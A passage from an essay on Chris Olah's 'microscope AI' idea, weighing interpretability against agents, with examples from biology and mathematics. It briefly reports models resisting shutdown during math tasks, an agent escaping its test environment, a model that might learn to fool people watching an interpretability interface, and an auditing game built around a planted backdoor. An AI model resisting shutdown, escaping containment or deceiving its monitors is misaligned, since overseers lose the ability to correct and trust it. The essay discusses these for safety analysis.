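A result on Alzheimer's disease is closer to what Olah had in mind. The company Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model, to predict DNA sequences and the chemical marks on them. The company then built a classifier on top of the model that detects Alzheimer's from the DNA fragments in a person's blood. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes what researchers found when they examined the system's internal workings.

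They found that nine internal features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. They had expected the chemical marks to matter most, because earlier research had linked those to the disease. They then built a much simpler classifier from 11 measurements of fragment length and tested it on 25 people from a separate study. It scored 0.78, meaning it would rank a random patient above a random healthy person 78% of the time, while guessing would score 0.5. Classifiers that used the chemical marks or estimates of which cells the DNA came from scored only 0.55 and 0.54, and one that combined all three kinds of measurement scored 0.84.

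This is microscope AI in almost every respect. People learned something unexpected from a predictive model, stated it in plain terms and used it without the model. On its *Life Sciences* page, Goodfire calls it the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model. But it is still a small finding. With 25 people, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.78 runs from 0.56 to 0.95, so the simple classifier might be barely better than guessing. The test group was independent, but the team that made the discovery also ran the test. Nobody has yet shown a biological reason for the link, and Goodfire accepts that fragment length might merely reflect a confounding factor.

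Evo 2's developers reported that the model, which was trained on genomes, has an internal feature that responds to prophages, which are viral DNA inside bacterial genomes. *LAMBDA*, a 2026 benchmark for finding prophages made by other researchers, tests that feature on new genomes. The feature worked cleanly on some and gave noisy or misplaced signals on others. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, it averaged 0.636, against 0.680 for an ordinary neural network classifier built on the same model. The feature is real, but someone who only wanted to find prophages would do better to train the classifier than to look inside the model.

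Sometimes the knowledge people want isn't in the model. Byrnes hoped in 2019 that interpretability researchers would extract causal relationships, which people need for planning, as well as features. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, catalogued more than 107,000 features in two models of gene activity in single cells. The models had learned which genes work together and which proteins interact, but very little about which genes control which others. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), Kendiukhov checked the connections inside the models against experiments that reduce gene activity. The connections predicted the right direction of change 56.4% of the time, not much better than chance. A drug developer wants to know what blocking a gene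 will do, and better interpretability tools would not get that out of these models.

### The cost of extraction

Sharkey and colleagues write that most scientists cannot currently use microscope AI because it requires expertise in machine learning and interpretability, as well as enough knowledge of the subject to recognize a significant new pattern. They say this combination is rare in many fields. In *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), Goodfire guessed that there were fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers in the world.

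Extraction also takes a lot of computation. The biological studies above mostly relied on sparse autoencoders, separate networks that researchers train to break a model's activity into simpler features. Nanda's team used about as much computation as it took to train GPT-3, and 20 petabytes of storage, to make sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, a family of fairly small Google models. Researchers then have to work out what the features mean. They can have a language model propose labels, but *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model that predicts protein structures, lists cost as a problem because not every group can afford to evaluate so many labels rigorously.

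Automation should make extraction faster and cheaper, and Goodfire already uses AI agents for its interpretability research. Using agents this way makes extraction more competitive but undermines the purpose of microscope AI, which is to avoid building agents. A team that needs agents to interpret its model may still be able to use weaker ones, or restrict them to that task.

### Asking the model instead

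People can usually find out what a language model has learned by asking it. Nanda recommends starting this way even for research on models themselves. When another group found that models sometimes resisted being shut down before they had finished a set of math problems, a member of his team investigated by reading the models' written reasoning and trying different prompts, without needing interpretability tools. The models had interpreted their instructions to mean that they should finish the problems. When the prompt said that allowing the shutdown was more important, the resistance disappeared.

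The strongest example of what outputs can deliver is in mathematics. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in the field. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. People dispute who deserves credit for the method, but not that the result came from the agents' proof. A computer could check that proof, so mathematicians could rely on it without knowing anything about what went on inside the model.

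Even a perfect microscope might not have found that proof. Inspection reveals what a network learned in training, and there is no particular reason to think the proof was already in the network. If all the agents ran the whole time, they did a combined 880,000 hours of work, or about a century. AI probably produces much of its new knowledge through this sort of work after training, and people who only inspect the network would have to do that work themselves.

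Outputs are less convincing when a computer can't check them. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports that about 950 agents searched a huge DNA database and found a system resembling the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Anthropic's experts don't know what the system does. *Anthropic's announcement of a 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) covers the argument that followed. Like the Alzheimer's result, this one needs experiments before anyone can judge its value, but the agents found the system without anyone having to interpret a model.

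Inspection is more likely to be competitive for models that cannot explain their outputs in words, such as AlphaZero, which produces moves, and Pleiades, which produces predictions about DNA. People can still study the outputs, as go players did, but outputs about DNA or proteins mean little to a human reader. The Alzheimer's researchers could see that their classifier worked, but they had to inspect the model before they could suggest that fragment length was the reason.

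Microscope AI could also help with answers that nobody can check. Suppose a model predicts that a treaty will make war less likely over the next 30 years. It can give reasons, but the reasons models give are sometimes not the real ones, and Nanda warns that models may not have access to the real ones. Inspecting the model might show that the forecast is based on the history of similar treaties, or that it mostly reflects what the person asking seemed to want. This would be useful, though a forecast based on the right history can still be wrong.

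## What advantages does Olah say understanding brings?

Olah accepted that microscopes would probably lose to agents as things stood. He hoped this might change, mostly because of what people could do with models they understood.

### Agents as a choice

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger reports that Olah liked to point out that AI safety researchers talk a lot about avoiding races to the bottom, yet seem to have accepted that somebody has to build agents. Olah argued that nothing forces anyone to build them. Agents are the default because many people who think about advanced AI see them as the shortest path to it. Hubinger named one exception, Eric Drexler, who had argued that very capable AI could consist of many separate services.

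This is true, but it helps Olah little. Researchers who were wrong about the shortest path could be corrected, but if Gwern is right, a lab that Olah persuaded would fall behind one he didn't. The belief is also harder to change now, because in 2019 it was a forecast about systems nobody had built, and companies now sell agents and use them in their own research. Olah therefore needed either a way to shorten the other path, which he thought much better interpretability tools might provide, or a way to get the whole field to change direction.

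### Deliberate design

Olah's main idea for changing the field was deliberate design. He wanted machine learning researchers to find out why a model behaves as it does and use that understanding to improve it. Researchers now mostly make progress by trial and error, trying a technique, checking a benchmark and keeping what works.

In the comments on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah wrote that most experiments give the researcher one or two bits of feedback at best, namely whether the loss (the model's error on its training objective) went up or down from a baseline. He wrote that understanding the resulting model could give orders of magnitude more feedback.

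A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. Even with ideal experiments, finding the best of a million equally likely designs would take about 20 such answers, since 2²⁰ is just over a million. Real experiments are much less efficient because each usually tests a single change. Olah's count slightly understates what researchers learn, since they also see how much the loss moved and how the model did on other tests, but they can seldom work out from those results what to change next.

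His example was the image-recognition network InceptionV1, whose neurons for 3D curvature and geometry all form in one place. Someone who wanted the network to handle curvature better might therefore add neurons there. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) explained that InceptionV1 has parallel branches that specialize. One has the 3D geometry detectors, while others have the curve detectors or the color detectors. He had also analyzed which features connect most strongly in the early layers of vision models without branches, and found similar groupings there.

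Olah admitted that this had achieved little. His team spent a long time studying the network and concluded that extra neurons might be useful in one place. Meanwhile, someone else "just went ahead and randomly added a bunch of new layers", tried a dozen other changes, and got much better results. He also saw a "formidable" competitor in neural architecture search, in which software tries many designs and keeps the ones that score best.

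Trial and error beats studying a model's internals when trials are cheap. Suppose such a study costs $200,000. If a training run costs $1,000, the study has to save 200 runs to pay for itself, but if a run costs $1 million, it only has to save one. Olah's argument should therefore be strongest for the largest models. But developers can get around the cost by testing changes on small models and extrapolating with scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's size and its loss. In his 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah praised scaling laws as a more systematic kind of engineering than "taking shots in the dark", and said he would feel safer if people designed networks that way. The field did become more deliberate, but by measuring models from the outside rather than by studying their internals.

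### Two kinds of understanding

Steven Byrnes thought the discussion was conflating understanding the weights and activations of a particular trained model with understanding why a certain architecture and learning algorithm suit a task. He considered understanding a trained model great for safety. He thought understanding design choices did a lot for capabilities but not much for safety, and that researchers would pursue it anyway because it would help them beat architecture search. He therefore argued that interpretability researchers should concentrate on trained models, which others might neglect.

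Olah replied that many people expect understanding trained models to lead to better design choices, and he used the feedback argument to explain how. He thought the best candidate for a capability gain from this approach was *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, a 2016 *Distill* article about the checkerboard patterns that often spoil generated images. The patterns come from a type of layer that enlarges an image by having each input write to several neighboring outputs. If each input writes to three outputs in a row and the next input starts two places along, every second output receives two contributions and the others receive one. Resizing the image before applying an ordinary layer removes the pattern. The article is a good example of understanding working better than trial and error, but it doesn't quite fit the feedback argument, because the insight comes from how the layer works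 and didn't require examining a trained model's neurons. Olah also noted that the gain was less in benchmark scores than in getting models to do what people intended.

Two years later, Olah told 80,000 Hours that he still had no compelling example of researchers using interpretability to make a network better. He said they had caught things worth worrying about, but he didn't know of cases where this had led to a fix.

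More recent evidence is mixed. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, mentions work that already uses such insights to improve models' performance while they are running. For training, it mostly describes opportunities. For example, some research suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't use a model's full depth effectively, which might help someone design a better algorithm. The survey calls moving from understanding to targeted improvements a "crucial next step", which is roughly where things stood when Olah discussed the idea in 2021. In Cammarata's work on InceptionV1, ordinary improvements to the architecture made the neurons easier to understand, rather than understanding leading to the improvements.

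A performance gain alone would not confirm Olah's argument. The fair comparison is between two teams with the same budget, one that studies the model's internals and one that spends the money on more experiments. The second team now has a stronger version of architecture search, because AI agents can propose changes to a model, run the experiments and read the results. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI's help. Automation makes trials cheaper, but it doesn't necessarily favor trial and error, because agents can also do interpretability research.

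### Who would use the better designs?

If deliberate design works, and developers can find the right place for extra curvature neurons, the resulting network could serve as a microscope or guide a robot equally well. A lab that deploys agents would have good reason to use the same insight, so deliberate design would make interpretability profitable without making microscopes competitive with agents.

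If labs needed interpretability to build good models, microscope AI would benefit indirectly. Labs would pay for better tools and train more people to use them, which would make it cheaper to extract knowledge from models. Hubinger noted that in the field Olah imagined, many researchers would spend their time cataloging what models had learned, which is effectively using them as microscopes already. This could narrow the gap between microscopes and agents in training competitiveness. Microscopes would still lag in performance competitiveness, though, and might fall further behind if the same research improved agents.

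Auditing and feedback during training, the uses of interpretability that Olah ranked above and just below deliberate design, also work on agents, so he could count on them without expecting anyone to give up agents. His team practiced auditing with a game in which one researcher secretly altered a network, for instance so that it labeled any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher had to work out the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. The game doesn't require the network to be a microscope. Feedback on how a model reaches its answers is equally general, though Olah and his coauthors warned that a model might learn to look right in the interface and so fool the people watching.

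### Does understanding speed up AI?

If understanding improves models, it could also bring dangerous ones sooner. Olah had seen this tension when he asked machine learning researchers at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability. Almost all of them wanted it to give them steps they could take to improve their models. He concluded that the field would grow much faster once it could do that, but that it would then also start to help capabilities.

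Olah argued that interpretability would speed up AI development only if deliberate design works better than automated search, and in that case the field would also shift to methods that he expected to help a lot with alignment. If automated search works better, interpretability would bring neither the speedup nor that benefit, but it would still be useful for auditing. Olah expected the good to outweigh the harm. He also expected interpretability to help with safety well before it could compete with trial and error, and said he would be more cautious about this argument if interpretability already seemed to be accelerating capabilities.

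A commenter called Raemon found the argument interesting but suspiciously clever, and suggested that partial understanding could be worse than none. Perhaps nobody can reach general intelligence with opaque methods, while moderately well-understood designs can reach it without being reliable enough to align.

Hubinger doubted the premise. Evolution produced general intelligence by blind search, and black-box methods were already powerful, so he thought they would probably produce it too, though perhaps more slowly. He compared AI development to a choice of roads, some shorter and some leading to systems that are easier to align. Interpretability adds roads of the second kind, and if one of them is the shortest, even developers who don't care about safety will take it.

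Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought the argument wasn't clever at all. He said that in most of science and engineering, people build things that work by understanding the parts and putting them together deliberately, so the direct effect of understanding AI better is AI that does what people want. Raemon's worry was a second-order effect that required more assumptions, and Shah gave such effects much less weight. He added that Raemon's model seemed to leave no good options, since any gradual route to full understanding would pass through the dangerous stage, and people would have to race through it or work in secret. Shah said his view would be much less accurate if AI improved in a sudden jump. Raemon still gave moderate probability to the danger of partial understanding.

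Hubinger has turned out to be right about the premise. Opaque methods did not stall without interpretability, since developers have built agents that solve famous open problems in mathematics while understanding only a small part of what happens inside them. That weakens Raemon's objection, but it also weakens Olah's case, because the shift in methods that was supposed to compensate for faster progress has not happened.

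The harm and the benefit may also be easier to separate than Olah assumed. He compared today's models to bridges built by piling up wood. Once engineers have seen a bridge properly analyzed, they notice when an analysis is missing, and Olah hoped that even partial understanding of models would make the remaining gaps look alarming in the same way. But a lab could use one insight to fix its training algorithm, keep the insight secret and otherwise build models as before, which would speed up AI without changing anyone's standards.

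### Changing the field

Olah saw two ways to get more people working on interpretability and deliberate design. Machine learning researchers might switch if they lacked the computing power to train the largest models, since they could still study models that others had trained. The work also offered plenty of easy discoveries and appealed to traditional scientific values. He also wanted to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already knew how to study circuits and pathways and would find experiments much easier to run on artificial networks.

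The obstacle was that universities hired and promoted machine learning researchers largely for papers that set new benchmark records, and gave little credit for careful descriptions of a network's insides. *Distill* was meant to help with this. It published explanations and visualizations with interactive diagrams, but it looked enough like an ordinary journal that researchers could get academic credit for them.

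Distill lasted about five years in that form. On July 2, 2021, Distill (2021) announced a one-year hiatus. The editors had become less sure that running a journal made more sense than encouraging authors to publish their own work. The journal format created a lot of friction, and the volunteers who ran it were burning out. Distill had therefore stopped serving as an adapter less than two years after Olah explained that purpose, though the hiatus doesn't show that researchers had lost interest in interpretability.

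In his review of Hubinger's post, Daniel Filan liked the idea that interpretability would become comparatively more accessible to small groups as the best models grew, but he thought the rewards for the effort were still too low compared with other things an enterprising researcher could do. He hoped to know in five years or so whether the reorientation had worked.

That time has now passed, and the hope has been only partly met. Interpretability has its own companies and teams at the leading labs, although few people work on it full-time. Olah kept recruiting, and in his 2023 talk he presented superposition, where a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them, as an important problem that people could work on without much computing power. The hope was also that the field would turn away from agents, but the leading labs have moved toward them.

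### Buying time

Olah's other route to microscopes relied on a coalition with very good tools and a strong lead, so the whole field didn't have to change. The coalition might keep its lead long enough to learn how to align agents or to gain a decisive advantage.

A simple model shows what this would take. Measure the lead *L* in months of a rival's progress, and suppose the coalition advances at a fraction *s* of the rival's speed while it sticks to microscopes. The rival catches up after

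*t* = *L* / (1 − *s*)

months. With a 12-month lead and half the rival's speed, the coalition has 24 months. If agents then let the rival double its pace, the same technical lead is worth only six months and *s* falls to a quarter, which leaves eight months. The coalition would have to solve alignment in that time, and it might have to build some agents in order to test its solution.

A lead over rivals seems to last less time than it used to. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes how well OpenAI's models predict a fixed set of the company's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. A rival 0.05 behind would have needed more than two years to catch up at the old pace, but would need about four months at the new one. The data come from a single company, and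 *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a concern that the shape of the curve is an artifact of how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that the test set is small.

Developers could instead agree to stop racing. In November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs adopt shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, and show that they have enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI argued that without shared rules, cautious labs would be left behind. It had itself paused work on its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped its test environment. The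 proposal does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or provide for penalties.

OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(*xᵢ*) )

*p*(*xᵢ*) is the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th piece of a text before seeing it, and *n* is the number of pieces. Lower perplexity is better, and its logarithm is the loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports such a limit but shows how easily a lab could game it. A model that never uses the letter Z gives zero probability to any text that contains one, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, however capable it is. Auditors would catch that trick, but they would need access to training data and algorithms to catch subtler ones.

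Kaplan replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan thinks the aim should be to avoid AI that improves itself without human oversight. But a limit on loss alone would be easy to game, and it would push labs to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Lorica gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning.

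Neither company proposed microscope AI, and a limit on perplexity alone would be a poor way to encourage it. It would restrict the predictive models that microscopes depend on, while leaving labs free to turn their existing predictors into better agents. A coalition that wanted microscopes would need to limit reinforcement learning or the deployment of agents. It would also face a version of what Larsen and colleagues call an overhang, where labs have made progress they haven't used, and anyone who breaks the agreement can use it to leap ahead. If Barak is right that a predictor needs only a little further training to become an agent, every microscope would be part of that overhang.

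Olah might welcome one part of the proposals. Pachocki wanted each limit to hold until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. Under that rule, a lab would need interpretability to move ahead, whether or not it led to better designs. Labs might still meet the milestone in other ways, such as by reading what models write as they reason, and those that met it would probably be allowed to build a more capable agent.

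### Understanding for its own sake

Olah also wanted microscopes for a reason that had little to do with competition. In the 2021 interview he imagined a future in which neural networks are safe but people are "just kind of irrelevant", living happy lives in a world they don't understand. He found this sad. Microscope AI was part of the best outcome he could picture for interpretability, in which people understand powerful systems so well that they become smarter themselves.

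The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, passed on a listener's worry that a superintelligent system might think in ways no human could follow. Olah answered with an argument from the designer Bret Victor. People can't hear ultrasound, but they can connect a microphone to an oscilloscope and see it. Tools might similarly give people access to thoughts they currently can't think, and a network that had such thoughts might even help provide the tools. Olah granted that this could fail beyond some level of ability, but said understanding systems somewhat smarter than humans would already be a big win for safety.

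In 2019 Olah wrote that he was probably "more motivated by aesthetics than optimism", and he returned to aesthetics at the end of his 2023 talk, describing the beautiful structure that he believes networks contain. He did not mention microscope AI in that talk. The safety goal he described was to be able to say that a model will never deliberately do a certain thing in any situation. This would be at least as useful for an agent as for microscope AI.

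People could use agents and still get much of what Olah wanted. A biologist whose agents run the experiments can also look inside a model to learn why a treatment works, and may care about the answer even if the agents could do their work without it.
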